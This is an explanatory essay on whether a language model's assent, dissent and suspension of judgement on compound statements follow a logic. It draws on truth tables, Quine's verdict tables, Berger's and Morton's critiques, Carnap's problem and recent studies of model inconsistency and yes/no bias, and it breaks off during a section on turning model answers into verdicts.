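# Do a language model's verdicts on compound statements follow a logic?

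## Truth, compound statements and what a language model answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will respond to almost any statement a user gives it. Philosophers call such a response a verdict. They distinguish assent (agreeing that the statement is true), dissent (denying it) and suspension of judgement, or suspension for short, which covers every case in which a speaker does neither, such as replying "I don't know". Many statements contain other statements as parts. For any speaker, human or machine, we can ask whether the verdict on the whole depends in a regular way on the verdicts on the parts and, if so, which logic the pattern matches.

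Suppose a user asks the same model three questions in separate conversations. The model says yes when asked whether people write on whiteboards with markers, no when asked whether they write on them with chalk, and yes when asked whether they write on them both with markers and with chalk. These answers cannot all be true, whatever people use to write on whiteboards. The example adapts one that Junias and Pacheco (2026) use in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* to illustrate a common failure, in which a model judges each part correctly but misjudges the statement that joins the parts with "and", "or" or "neither/nor". *When Verification Fails* (2026) reports a related error in the checking of scientific claims, where models from several families accept a claim that asserts several things when the evidence supports only some of them.

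### Truth functions and their tables

Logicians call a statement such as "people write on whiteboards with markers and with chalk" a compound, and the simpler statements inside it its components. "Not" makes a compound out of a single component, while "and", "or" and "if" join two. In classical logic, the system that most introductory courses teach, every statement has exactly one truth value, true or false. The truth value of a compound depends only on the truth values of its components, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* explains. Marcos, Přenosil and Egré, in *Many-Valued Logic*, treat classical logic as the two-valued member of a large family of systems that differ in how many truth values they allow.

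A truth function is a rule that determines the truth value of a compound statement from the truth values of its components. A table can show the whole rule for two components, because their truth values have only four possible combinations.

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
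| false | false | true | false | false |

"Not" swaps the two values. "A and B" is true only when both components are true, and "A or B" is false only when both are false. This "or" is therefore true when both components are true, unlike the "or" in "soup or salad", which usually means one or the other. The same rules cover longer compounds. For "neither A nor B", we apply "not" to each component and then "and" to the results, which gives true only in the bottom row, where both components are false. A table for *n* components has 2ⁿ rows, so three components need eight. The classical "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, which makes it equivalent to "not A, or B". Philosophers still dispute whether the everyday "if" works that way.

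Some words that join statements, such as "because", have no truth table. Even if the road is wet and it rained, "The road is wet because it rained" may be false, since a burst pipe may have wetted the road. So it would not be an error if a model's verdicts on "because" statements did not follow a pattern set by its verdicts on their components. "Not", "and" and "or" do have truth tables, so they are the natural place to look for such a pattern.

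In the whiteboard case, let A be the statement about markers and B the statement about chalk. The model's answers about the components correspond to the truth-table row in which A is true and B is false. In that row "A and B" is false, which is why the model's answers clash. The table covers only truth and falsity, so it has no row for the answer "I don't know". In 1974 the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed tabulating verdicts instead of truth values, and he used the term "verdict functions" for the rules that such tables express.

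### Valid arguments and classical laws

An argument is valid when no combination of truth values makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, give an everyday example. If either Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book, and Jane is not watching a show, then John is reading a book. The "or" premise is true in the top three rows of the table, and the other premise rules out the top two, leaving one row, in which John is reading. Now keep the "or" premise, add that Jane is watching a show, and conclude that John isn't reading a book. This argument is invalid because in the top row Jane is watching a show and John is reading a book, but people can still find it convincing. The human participants in Wang and Shi's study scored 69% on valid arguments of the "or"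 type and 59% on invalid ones (some versions added "may" or "must"), so people also make errors in judging classical validity.

Under the law of excluded middle, every statement of the form "A or not A" is true. Either the 9:15 train has left or it hasn't, and a traveller can be sure of that without looking at the platform. Under the law of non-contradiction, no statement of the form "A and not A" is true, so the train cannot both have left and not have left. Both laws follow from the table, because "not A" always has the opposite value to A.

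The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites a model that violated the principle of non-contradiction. Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and "true" again when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. The two answers cannot both be correct, but the model did not assent to the single compound "an albatross is an organism and is not an organism". A speaker can easily assent to two incompatible statements through inattention, whereas a listener would wonder what a speaker who assented to the compound could mean.

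More surprisingly, every statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic, a feature logicians call explosion. Suppose that one page of a café's website lists the café as open on Mondays, another lists it as closed on Mondays, and a reader believes both. Since the café is open on Mondays, it is also true that the café is open on Mondays or the Moon is made of cheese, because an "or" statement needs only one true component. But the café is not open on Mondays, so the Moon is made of cheese, by the same form of argument that had John reading his book. The table gives the same result more directly. No row makes "A" and "not A" true together, so no row makes the premises true and the conclusion false, whatever the conclusion is. Priest, Tanaka and Weber (2026), in *Paraconsistent Logic*, note that most of the standard alternatives to classical logic share this feature. Anyone who collected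 the answers of a system like the one with the albatross and reasoned from them classically could therefore derive any statement.

A nonclassical logic gives up some classical law. Intuitionistic logicians give up excluded middle, because they count a statement as true only when there is a proof of it, and some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation. Many-valued logicians give up bivalence to allow for borderline cases, such as "this man is tall" said of a man of middling height. Morgan (1998), in *Many-valued logics*, defines bivalence as the thesis that true and false are the only truth values and every sentence has one of them. Paraconsistent logicians give up explosion, so that someone with inconsistent information can keep reasoning from it and, in the spirit of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, can treat an inconsistent theory as needing repair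 rather than dismiss it as absurd.

These alternatives affect how one should read a model's answers. A model that suspends judgement on both A and "A or not A" has failed to recognise a classical law, but an intuitionist with no proof of A or of not A might do the same on purpose. Answers that depart from the classical truth tables may therefore follow another logic or no logic, and a single answer will seldom show which.

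### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the procedure in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A neural network, which is a large web of numerical weights, takes in the text so far and computes the probability of each possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The model produces a "yes" through one or more rounds of this, not by looking up the statement in a stored list of verdicts.

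The program usually picks a token partly by chance. If the network gives "Yes" a probability of 70% and "No" a probability of 30%, plain sampling will produce "No" in about three conversations out of ten. Most systems have a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the probability of "Yes" rises to about 77%, and at zero the program always takes the most likely token. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models for probability judgements at 0.7, while Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, used zero for every model that let them control it.

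Chance alone can produce a clash like the one about whiteboards. Suppose a model says yes with probability 0.9 to each of A, B and "A and B", asked in separate conversations. Its answers fit the classical truth table if all three are yes, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or if it says no to the compound and to at least one component, which has probability 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019. The answers will therefore clash in about a quarter of trials, even though the model hasn't changed between conversations. An experimenter who asks each question only once can't tell a chance clash from a persistent one.

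Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which means picking more tokens before the verdict. In the tests reported in *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), this reasoning averaged from about 400 tokens per answer for GPT-6.1 Sol to 16,900 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The verdict depends on the text before it, so a different choice early in the reasoning can lead to a different verdict.

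Training determines the probabilities. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of words of text. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on responses that people have ranked, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Rewarding helpfulness encourages the model to commit to an answer, while rewarding honesty encourages it to admit doubt, so when it suspends judgement depends partly on how its developers balanced the two. Saying "I'm not sure" is therefore partly a learned habit, and may not reflect whether the model would answer correctly if pressed.

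Even after training, a model's settings can change how readily it suspends judgment. Gu and Chen gave GPT-5.4 250 questions about "all" and "some", each with a definite answer, and let it reply "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". The model chose "Cannot be determined" 5 times with reasoning switched off and 119 times with reasoning effort set to high. All 119 of those answers were wrong, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 52.4%. Since the model could answer nearly all the questions correctly with reasoning off, the drop came from its being less ready to commit to an answer.

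### Correct answers and consistent answers

It is easy to confuse whether a model's answers are correct, whether they are consistent with one another, and whether they follow a logic. A tester checks correctness by comparing each answer with the facts. Checking consistency means comparing the answers with each other, which a tester can do without knowing any of the facts. To show that the answers follow a logic, a tester must also find a rule that connects verdicts on components with verdicts on compounds and holds across many different statements.

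If a model's answers are all correct, they are also consistent, because truths do not contradict each other. But consistent answers can all be wrong, as when a model denies that Canberra is the capital of Australia and affirms that Canberra is not the capital.

A model can also answer most questions correctly and still be inconsistent, as Gu and Chen's main result illustrates. They wrote 350 yes-or-no problems and restated each one in four other ways, for instance by adding a double negation (asking whether it is false that cats are not mammals). In April 2026 GPT-5.4-mini, without reasoning, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3% of the problems. If the restatements had been no harder than the originals and the errors independent, the second figure would have been near 95%. Rewording in the passive voice had little effect. Most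 of the drop came from double negation and from contraposition, which turns "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P".

Gu and Chen's measure mixes consistency with correctness, because it counts a problem as consistent only when all five answers are right. A model that gave the same wrong answer throughout would score zero. Something close to that happened with the questions about "all" and "some". At high effort, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 original questions and to 38 of the 50 double negations. In at least 12 problems, therefore, it gave that wrong answer to both the statement and its double negation. The measure counts those problems as inconsistent, even though the two answers agree.

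Potash keeps the two apart. He asked seven current models, in separate calls, for the probability of some event and for the figures from which one could work it out. In one type of problem the model sees the track record of a news source and a report from it. It estimates how likely the claim X in the report is, how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely X is on each supposition about the source. Probability theory then requires that

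P(X) = P(careful) × P(X | careful) + P(careless) × P(X | careless).

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two sides differed on average by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. But estimates that agreed were not necessarily accurate. On problems where the two sides nearly matched, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimate still missed the true probability by the equivalent of about six percentage points in the middle of the scale. Inconsistency was still a useful warning sign, since each model's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on problems where its figures disagreed badly as on those where they agreed. Potash points out that part of this is automatic, because when two estimates of the same quantity are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

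Filbry and colleagues report worse results, for older models and questions about the future. For example, they asked each model, in separate conversations, how likely a Democrat was to win the 2028 US presidential election and how likely a non-Democrat was to win. A model that answered 50% and 55% would contradict itself, since the two figures must add up to 100%. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the cases contained a violation of this general kind for almost every model and rule of probability they tested. When the questions came one after another in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules but lack a lasting common representation to apply them to. That seems right, although it also means that the single conversation is an easier test,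 because a model whose earlier answer of 50% is in the conversation only needs to subtract it from 100%.

The age of the models may explain some of the difference between these results and Potash's, but the type of question probably matters too. Potash's problems include the evidence, whereas a forecast about 2028 comes with none, so the model has to form a new judgement each time. Consistency across conversations is easier when the question fixes the answer and the calculation is short. All seven models Potash tested were close to consistent on the simpler problems that stated every probability. Their disagreements grew when the records used words such as "usually" or when the claim X combined several smaller claims, and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed some lasting conflicts even where a problem gave every number.

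Philosophers disagree about whether inconsistency is a fault in a language model. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models and not to others. One can study the pattern of a model's verdicts without settling that question, much as a linguist can describe a dialect without judging whether it is correct.

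The informative cases for testing whether a model's verdicts follow a logic are those in which the model is wrong or uncertain. A model that answered yes to everything would always satisfy the tables for "and" and "or" and would fail only the table for "not". A model that answered every question correctly would satisfy every classical table, even if its verdicts on compounds didn't depend on its verdicts on their components. If a model wrongly answers no when asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, a tester can ask whether Canberra is the capital of Australia and Paris is the capital of France. A second "no" would be factually wrong but would follow the table for "and", given the model's first answer.

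## Quine's verdict functions and Berger's test of them

A tester who asks a model about Canberra and Paris assumes that "and" has its textbook meaning in the model's answers. Quine wanted to know how anyone could find this out about a speaker. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist studying a people whose language no outsider has ever learned. The linguist can say a sentence to a speaker in suitable circumstances and note whether the speaker assents or dissents, but can do little else. Quine argued that this is enough to find the words for "not", "and" and "or". He also thought that a linguist who had found them would know all of the people's truth-functional logic. Someone who records a language model's verdicts is in a similar position, although the model's words at least look like English.

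### Finding "not", "and" and "or" in an unknown language

Under Quine's tests, an expression means "not" if it turns short sentences that speakers assent to into sentences they dissent from, and vice versa. A word means "and" if speakers assent to its compounds when, and only when, they would assent to both components. A word means "or" if speakers dissent from its compounds when, and only when, they would dissent from both components.

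Suppose the linguist already knows the sentences for "It is raining" and "The river is high", and hears speakers join them with the word *ka*. When the river is high, the speakers assent to the joined sentence if it is raining but not if it is dry. If the pattern holds for other pairs of sentences, *ka* means "and". If the speakers had assented in both cases, and had dissented only when it was dry and the river was low, *ka* would have meant "or". Quine thought there was nothing more to understand about a word once it had passed such a test.

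The tests use short components because people lose track of long ones. Quine did not count a speaker's confusion as evidence against a translation, but he gave no rule for telling confusion from a different use of the word being translated. With a language model, this problem may arise even in short sentences. A double negation was enough to produce many of the errors Gu and Chen found.

Quine's tests rule out a people who believe contradictions. The French scholar Lucien Lévy-Bruhl had attributed a "prelogical mentality" to some societies, an idea he later gave up. Suppose a traveller reports that certain islanders accept a sentence that translates as "P and not P". If their word for "and" passes Quine's test, they must assent to both P and "not P". But if their word for "not" passes its test, anyone who assents to P dissents from "not P". So the islanders can't accept the sentence while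 using the two words as "and" and "not". Quine concluded that the traveller had mistranslated the sentence.

We make similar allowances in familiar languages. The Spanish *no hay nada* literally says "there isn't nothing" but means "there is nothing", and nobody concludes that Spanish speakers reject the law of double negation. When someone answers a question with "yes and no", we suppose they are taking it in two senses. Quine thought that people generally follow the same maxim, that when a speaker seems to say something absurd, a difference of language is a more likely explanation than silliness.

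### Changing the subject

Quine applied this reasoning to logicians in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970). On his view, a logician who rejects a classical law does not really disagree with anyone, because words such as "not" and "or" no longer have the same meaning as that logician uses them. "When he tries to deny the doctrine," Quine wrote, "he only changes the subject." If he was right, a model's verdicts could never show that it followed a nonclassical logic, but at most that its "or" differed in meaning from ours.

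Morton (1973), in *Denying the Doctrine and Changing the Subject*, replied that Quine had overlooked the distinction between strong and weak deviance. Someone is strongly deviant if they persistently assent to the negation of a classical theorem, whatever arguments they hear, and only weakly deviant if they persistently fail to assent to a classical theorem. Intuitionists are weakly deviant about excluded middle. They do not accept every instance of "A or not A", but they do not deny any instance. They can prove "not not (A or not A)", so denying an instance would contradict something they can prove.

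Quine relied on a maxim of translation, "save the obvious", which Morton found ambiguous. It could mean that foreign speakers must assent to the translation of anything obvious to us. This rule would count against a translation on which they fail to accept "A or not A", but it would not exclude speakers who accept contradictions, because people who accept "A and not A" might well accept "not (A and not A)" too. The maxim could also mean that we must never translate a sentence the speakers accept into an obvious falsehood. This second rule would exclude accepted contradictions but not the intuitionist's reluctance to accept "A or not A". Quine needs both rules to exclude both kinds of deviance, and Morton found neither believable in general. Whole cultures have accepted that the earth is flat, for example, and we don't correct them by translating their word for "flat" as "round".

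Morton also argued that a logic could change without any existing word changing its meaning. Suppose English acquires a new theoretical term, and scientists start to draw unorthodox inferences with it. Every old sentence still translates into itself. The new sentences have no translation into the old language, so Quine's rules for translation do not apply to them.

Sometimes, though, an apparent disagreement about logic is only a difference in meaning. Morton jokingly described a Montana dialect whose speakers say "Butte is in Montana or Missoula is too" and infer B from "A or B". Their "or" simply means our "and". He contrasted them with an imaginary community of Dutch people who reason as intuitionists in everyday life. Their "or" and "not" support many of the same inferences as ours, and most ordinary conversation would reveal no difference. We could also follow the reasoning that led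 them to distrust some classical arguments, whether or not we agreed with it. Morton thought that these two sides really do disagree about logic. Hjortland (2019), in *Disagreement about logic*, argues that genuine disagreement is possible even if the two sides mean different things by "if", "or" and "not".

A language model that discusses recipes and train times in ordinary English uses "or" much as we do. Morton's comparison suggests that a few strange verdicts on "or" statements are then poor evidence that the model means something else by the word. Unless we can find reasoning that leads from the ordinary uses to the strange ones, the verdicts are also poor evidence of a rival logic, and a mistake is the better guess.

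### From truth tables to verdict tables

Weak deviants often neither assent nor dissent, and the 1960 tests give that response no role of its own. Quine gave it one in *The Roots of Reference* (1974), a book about how a child could learn a language from what it can observe. A child can observe adults assenting to sentences, dissenting from them or declining to do either, but cannot observe in the same way which sentences are true. Quine therefore distinguished verdict functions from truth functions, and considered verdict functions more primitive because a learner could pick them up from other people's behaviour.

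The verdict table for "not" has three rows.

| A | not A |
|---|---|
| assent | dissent |
| suspension | suspension |
| dissent | assent |

With two components there are nine combinations.

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| assent | assent | assent | assent |
| assent | suspension | suspension | assent |
| assent | dissent | dissent | assent |
| suspension | assent | suspension | assent |
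| suspension | suspension | dissent or suspension | assent or suspension |
| suspension | dissent | dissent | suspension |
| dissent | assent | dissent | assent |
| dissent | suspension | dissent | suspension |
| dissent | dissent | dissent | dissent |

Most of the entries are what one would expect from the truth tables. If I accept that the shop is open but don't know whether it sells stamps, I can't say whether it is open and sells stamps. If I know that it is closed, I can deny that it is open and sells stamps, even if I don't know whether it sells them. From the 1960 test for "and", the linguist learned only that speakers assent in the top row and nowhere else. The new table also specifies whether they dissent or suspend judgment in seven of the other eight rows.

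The remaining row, in which the speaker suspends on both components, contains a blind cell for "and" and another for "or". Quine called this the "blind quarter" of the table and illustrated it with small animals. If you glimpse something small and furry in a dark house, you may suspend on both "It is a mouse" and "It is a chipmunk". You still dissent from "It is a mouse and it is a chipmunk", because nothing is both. If you are sure that it is one or the other, you assent to "It is a mouse or it is a chipmunk".

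The second statement could instead be about where the animal is. You don't know whether it is a mouse, and you don't know whether it is in the kitchen. You suspend on both "It is a mouse and it is in the kitchen" and "It is a mouse or it is in the kitchen". Your verdicts on the components are the same as in the chipmunk example, but your verdicts on the compounds have changed because the components are related differently. The separate verdicts on the components don't include that relation.

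The blind cells matter most for the laws that divide classical logicians from their rivals. The table for "not" requires someone who suspends on A to suspend on "not A" as well. The verdict on "A or not A" then falls into the blind cell for "or", where both assent and suspension are permissible, so a classical logician who assents and an intuitionist who suspends both conform to the table. Quine accepted this consequence. He described two-valued logic as a piece of theory that people learn less directly, and said that an intuitionist could observe speakers without being persuaded to adopt it. He also suggested that the law of excluded middle, though true, might be synthetic, meaning that people do not learn its truth simply by learning to use "or" and "not".

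By 1974 Quine no longer expected verdicts to reveal all of a people's propositional logic. But he still thought the tables captured something basic about "not", "and" and "or" that classical and intuitionist speakers could agree on.

### Three ways to obey the tables

The philosopher Alan Berger examined that idea in *Quine on "Alternative Logics" and Verdict Tables* (1980). He showed that speakers can obey the tables perfectly and still have no recognisable logic.

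The simplest case is a speaker who suspends judgement on every sentence. The table for "not" pairs suspension with suspension, so the speaker obeys it. Every "and" or "or" statement has two suspended components, so its verdict lies in a blind cell, where suspension is permissible. The speaker therefore obeys all three tables without accepting any law of logic or rejecting any contradiction. A chatbot that answered "I'm not sure" to everything would also obey them, and so would pass a test that a chatbot answering yes to everything would fail.

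Quine's linguist might never get as far as translating such a speaker, because finding the word for "and" requires some sentences that the speaker assents to. But a less extreme case raises the same difficulty. Imagine a woman who gives ordinary verdicts on everything she has observed, and who suspends on a compound whenever she suspends on both its components. She gives the linguist plenty of evidence, and her verdicts fit the tables. (With suspension in both blind cells, they are the tables of strong Kleene logic, which is three-valued.) Yet she assents to "A or not A" only when she already has a verdict on A. The tables connect her verdicts with one another, but do not require her to accept any sentence outright.

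Berger's next speaker accepts an absurd sentence. He suspends on S, "There is a mouse in the attic", and therefore, by the table for "not", also on "not S". Since he suspends on both components of "S and not S", he may suspend on it too. He is then asked about "(S and not S) or (S and not S)". Its two components are the same sentence, on which he has suspended, so the verdict falls into the blind cell for "or", where he may assent.

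He has assented to a statement that is false in every row of its truth table. Quine had a good argument that nobody whose words pass his tests can assent to "P and not P" itself. The argument does not apply to this longer sentence, although the two are equivalent in classical logic. In Morton's terms, the tables permit strong deviance as well as weak.

Adding a rule that "X or X" must receive the same verdict as X would exclude this speaker. But that rule is itself a law of logic, and the linguist was supposed to be finding out which laws the speakers accept. One could keep adding such rules until only classical speakers were left, but that result would come mostly from the rules rather than the verdict tables.

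Berger also found that "or" is not the only connective that can have its verdict table. In classical logic "or" is associative, meaning that "(A or B) or C" is equivalent to "A or (B or C)". A connective can have the same verdict table as "or" without being associative. The dark house example can show this for a connective we will call *zor*. In that example, the speaker suspends on "mouse", "chipmunk" and "in the kitchen".

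She assents to "mouse *zor* chipmunk", as the blind cell permits. She must then assent to "(mouse *zor* chipmunk) *zor* in the kitchen", because she has already assented to one of its components. But she suspends on "chipmunk *zor* in the kitchen". She has now suspended on both components of "mouse *zor* (chipmunk *zor* in the kitchen)", so she may suspend on that compound too. If she does, the two groupings receive different verdicts even though she has followed the table throughout.

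If those verdicts reflect the correct use of *zor*, then *zor* has no truth table. The only truth function that gives "true" whenever a component is true, and "false" when both are false, is "or", which is associative. So a linguist who relied on the verdict table alone could mistake a word that is not a truth function for one that is. This is more damaging to Quine than the speaker who never commits himself, because it affects how the linguist identifies the words, not merely which laws people accept about them.

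Someone testing a language model can guard against some of these possibilities with checks beyond the verdict table. One is to compare the model's verdict on X with its verdict on "X or X". Another is to regroup a longer compound and see whether the verdict changes. Each check tests only one law, so a model could pass the regrouping check and still fail the repetition check.

### The intuitionist's "not"

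In those three cases the tables are too permissive. Berger's result about intuitionist negation shows that the table for "not" is also too strict, because it excludes a use of the word that many logicians understand.

If nobody has proved or refuted a mathematical statement P, an intuitionist suspends judgment on both P and "P or not P". But she dissents from "not (P or not P)", because she can refute it. If it were true, P could not be true, since P would give us "P or not P". So we would have "not P". But "not P" also gives us "P or not P", which contradicts what we supposed. An intuitionist accepts each of these steps, so she also accepts the conclusion "not not (P or not P)", which is the theorem that Morton mentions.

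She suspends on "P or not P" but dissents from "not (P or not P)". Since she suspends on the first, the table for "not" requires her to suspend on the second too. A linguist who applied the table strictly would have to conclude that her word "not" does not express negation.

Weakening "dissent" to mean only that the speaker declines to assert the sentence doesn't help. The intuitionist has no proof of P and no proof of "not P", so she would dissent from both. That would violate a different row of the table, in which anyone who dissents from P assents to "not P".

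Quine's earlier test for "not", from 1960, does not run into this trouble. It requires only what the intuitionist already does, which is to dissent from "not A" when she assents to A, and to assent to "not A" when she takes A to be refuted. The conflict comes from the middle row, which Quine added to allow for suspension. That row is natural in a classical logic, because A and "not not A" are equivalent and a speaker who has no view about A should have none about "not A". For the intuitionist the two are not equivalent, and she may be able to refute "not A" while A remains open.

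This limits what one can conclude when a model breaks the middle row. The most likely cause is an ordinary inconsistency, since few users ask chatbots to reason intuitionistically. But an intuitionist can give the same pair of verdicts on principle. To tell the two apart, one would have to look at which statements produce the mismatches. An intuitionist's mismatches come from statements that she cannot prove but whose negations she can refute. Intuitionism would not explain mismatches scattered over questions about birds and capital cities.

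### What Quine and others said later

Berger continued his criticism in a second paper, *A Central Problem for a Speech-Dispositional Account of Logic and Language*, which appeared with a comment by Quine in *Perspectives on Quine* (Barrett and Gibson 1990). A speech disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if asked, such as assenting to "It's warm in here" in a warm room. Quine wanted to describe the understanding of language in terms of these tendencies because other people can observe them.

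Quine's view of logical laws later changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* describes his 1991 definition, which counts a sentence such as "Bachelors are unmarried" as analytic for a native speaker who learned that it was true by learning to use its words. If the consequences of analytic sentences are also analytic, Quine thought, then perhaps all the truths of first-order logic (the logic of "not", "and", "or", "if", "all" and "some") are too, including excluded middle, which he had been inclined to leave out in 1974. He also accepted that some changes of belief involve a change of meaning.

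This later view partially answers Berger. People who learn "or" may learn certain whole sentences along with it, and may learn to accept some inferences as a matter of course. The evidence for what they mean would then include much more than a verdict table. But this answer gives up the appealing simplicity of the original proposal, which let a linguist identify "or" from a few short sentences and then read the laws off its truth table.

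Considering richer kinds of behaviour may not be enough to recover classical logic. Shapiro, in *Dialectical Dispositions and Logic*, considers speakers' dispositions to challenge assertions and to meet challenges, which tell an observer more than a bare yes or no. He argues that if the function of "and", "or" and "not" is to convey those dispositions, the resulting logic is very weak, weaker even than the part shared by minimal logic (intuitionistic logic without explosion) and first-degree entailment (a paraconsistent logic). Besson (2010), in *Understanding the Logical Constants and Dispositions*, argues that understanding a word such as "if" does not fundamentally consist in being disposed to infer according to its rules. If she is right, a speaker's dispositions could match a logic exactly and still leave open whether the speaker understood the words.

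### Carnap's problem

A tester could look at inferences instead of single verdicts, but even knowing every valid inference of classical propositional logic would not settle the truth tables for "not", "and" and "or". Rudolf Carnap, a leading philosopher of logical empiricism, showed this in *Formalization of Logic* (1943).

The difficulty concerns ways of assigning "true" and "false" to all the sentences of a language. An assignment respects an inference if it never makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Ordinary assignments, which follow the truth tables, respect every valid inference. Carnap found that some assignments that violate the truth tables do too. Bonnay and Westerståhl explain the two kinds in *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem* (2016).

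One assignment makes every sentence true. Under it, no argument has true premises and a false conclusion, because no sentence is false. But it makes both A and "not A" true, so "not" doesn't have its usual truth table.

The other kind makes at least one sentence false. A typical example counts tautologies, which are sentences that are true in every row of their truth tables, as true and all other sentences as false. Whatever follows from tautologies is itself a tautology, so this assignment also respects every valid inference. But neither "It is raining" nor its negation is a tautology, so both count as false, while the "or" statement that joins them, "It is raining or it is not raining", counts as true. "And" keeps its normal table in all the assignments that Carnap found, and this asymmetry between "and" and "or" worried him.

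The second assignment is bizarre as a description of the world but quite ordinary as a record of what someone assents to. A logician who knew no facts about the world, for example, would assent to every tautology, dissent from every contradiction and suspend judgment on the rest. If we write "true" next to the sentences she assents to and "false" next to all the others, we get Carnap's example. Her verdicts also fit Quine's verdict tables. An observer who mistook her assents for truths would wrongly conclude that her "or" did not mean "or".

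Philosophers disagree about how serious Carnap's discovery is. Alonzo Church, who reviewed the book, did not think the discovery required revising classical logic, and Koslow (2021), in *Carnap's Problem*, defends Church. Carnap proposed to strengthen the rules of proof. One of his methods allows an inference to have several conclusions, at least one of which must be true if the premises are. The rule that leads from "A or B" to the pair of conclusions A, B then rules out assignments that make "A or B" true but A and B both false. Other logicians have added rejection as a basic act alongside assertion.

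These methods work for propositional logic, but Bonnay and Westerståhl doubt that they explain how someone could learn the meanings from inferences alone. Someone who understands a list of alternative conclusions arguably understands "or" already, and someone who understands the contrast between assertion and rejection may already understand negation. Their second doubt also applies to Quine's linguist, who has to recognise dissent before looking for the word "not".

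Bonnay and Westerståhl prefer to restrict the assignments. They require each assignment to be compositional, which means that the value of a compound depends only on the values of its components and how they are combined. Natural languages seem to be roughly compositional, which helps explain how people can understand sentences they have never heard. Bonnay and Westerståhl also require at least one sentence to be false. With these two assumptions, the classical inferences do fix the truth tables.

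The argument for "or" is short. Suppose that A and B are both false. By compositionality, replacing B with A cannot change the value of the compound, because the two have the same value. Writing *v* for the assignment, we have

*v*(A or B) = *v*(A or A).

But A follows from "A or A", so if "A or A" were true, A would be true. Since A is false, both "or" statements are false, as in the usual table. When at least one of A and B is true, "A or B" must be true because it follows from either of them.

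"Not" must also have its normal table. A contradiction entails every sentence, including the false one we assumed exists, so contradictions must be false. The negation of a contradiction is a tautology and must be true. By compositionality, "not" therefore turns every false sentence into a true one. If a sentence A and its negation were both true, "A and not A" would be true, because "and" always has its normal table. But contradictions are false, so "not" turns every true sentence into a false one.

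Compositionality and the rules of classical logic do not fully determine what "all" and "some" mean. They allow "all" to mean "all the members of some favoured group", as long as the group includes everything the language can name. Bonnay and Westerståhl exclude this by also assuming that the meanings of logical words stay the same when objects are swapped for one another. Quine found a comparable limit in 1960, concluding that only the truth-functional part of logic had clear tests in terms of assent and dissent.

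Their solution is convincing for truth values, but it does not justify reading a logic off verdicts, because verdicts are not compositional. "Mouse" and "chipmunk" receive the same verdicts as "mouse" and "in the kitchen", but the compounds may receive different ones. The step in the proof that replaces B with A therefore fails for verdicts. If I suspend judgment on both "mouse" and "chipmunk", I can still assent to "mouse or chipmunk" while suspending judgment on "mouse or mouse".

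We can restore compositionality by giving each sentence a richer value than a verdict. In the final part of their paper, Bonnay and Westerståhl let the value of a sentence be the set of possible situations in which it is true. They prove that the classical inferences then still give "not", "and", "or" and "if" their normal meanings, provided that a simple sentence may have any set of situations as its value. In the dark house, the set of situations in which the animal is a mouse overlaps with the set in which it is in the kitchen, but not with the set in which it is a chipmunk. A speaker suspends on a sentence that is true in some of the situations she considers possible and false in others. We can't tell from her "I don't know" which situations make the sentence true, and the verdict on a compound may depend on that.

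## Turning a model's answers into verdicts

Quine's linguist records stable dispositions to assent and dissent. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the nearest thing it has to a disposition is the probability that it will assent, dissent or suspend judgment when given a statement in a particular wording and with particular settings. There are several ways to estimate this probability, and each loses some information.

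### Labels, probabilities and free text

The simplest method is to have the model reply with a single label, such as "yes" or "no". A program can count these replies without interpreting them, but it can't distinguish a verdict from a bias toward one of the labels. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the two by varying how the questions were worded and labelled, in 1.35 million trials that put twenty moral dilemmas to ten frontier models. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed it. Huang also swapped the order of the answer words and replaced them with neutral letters.

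On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no". The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this, and its position after "yes" for the other 0.21. Such a model may answer "no" both when asked whether it approves of something and when asked whether it opposes it. In a verdict table, those answers would look like dissent from both A and "not A", although they may only reflect the bias towards the word. GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias in the ordinary yes/no comparison, but with neutral letters it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42.

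A tester also can't apply a standard correction for a model's bias towards certain answers, because the bias varies in size and direction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing the answer options for English questions from neutral letters to "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. This happened whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. Other studies find that models lean towards "true".

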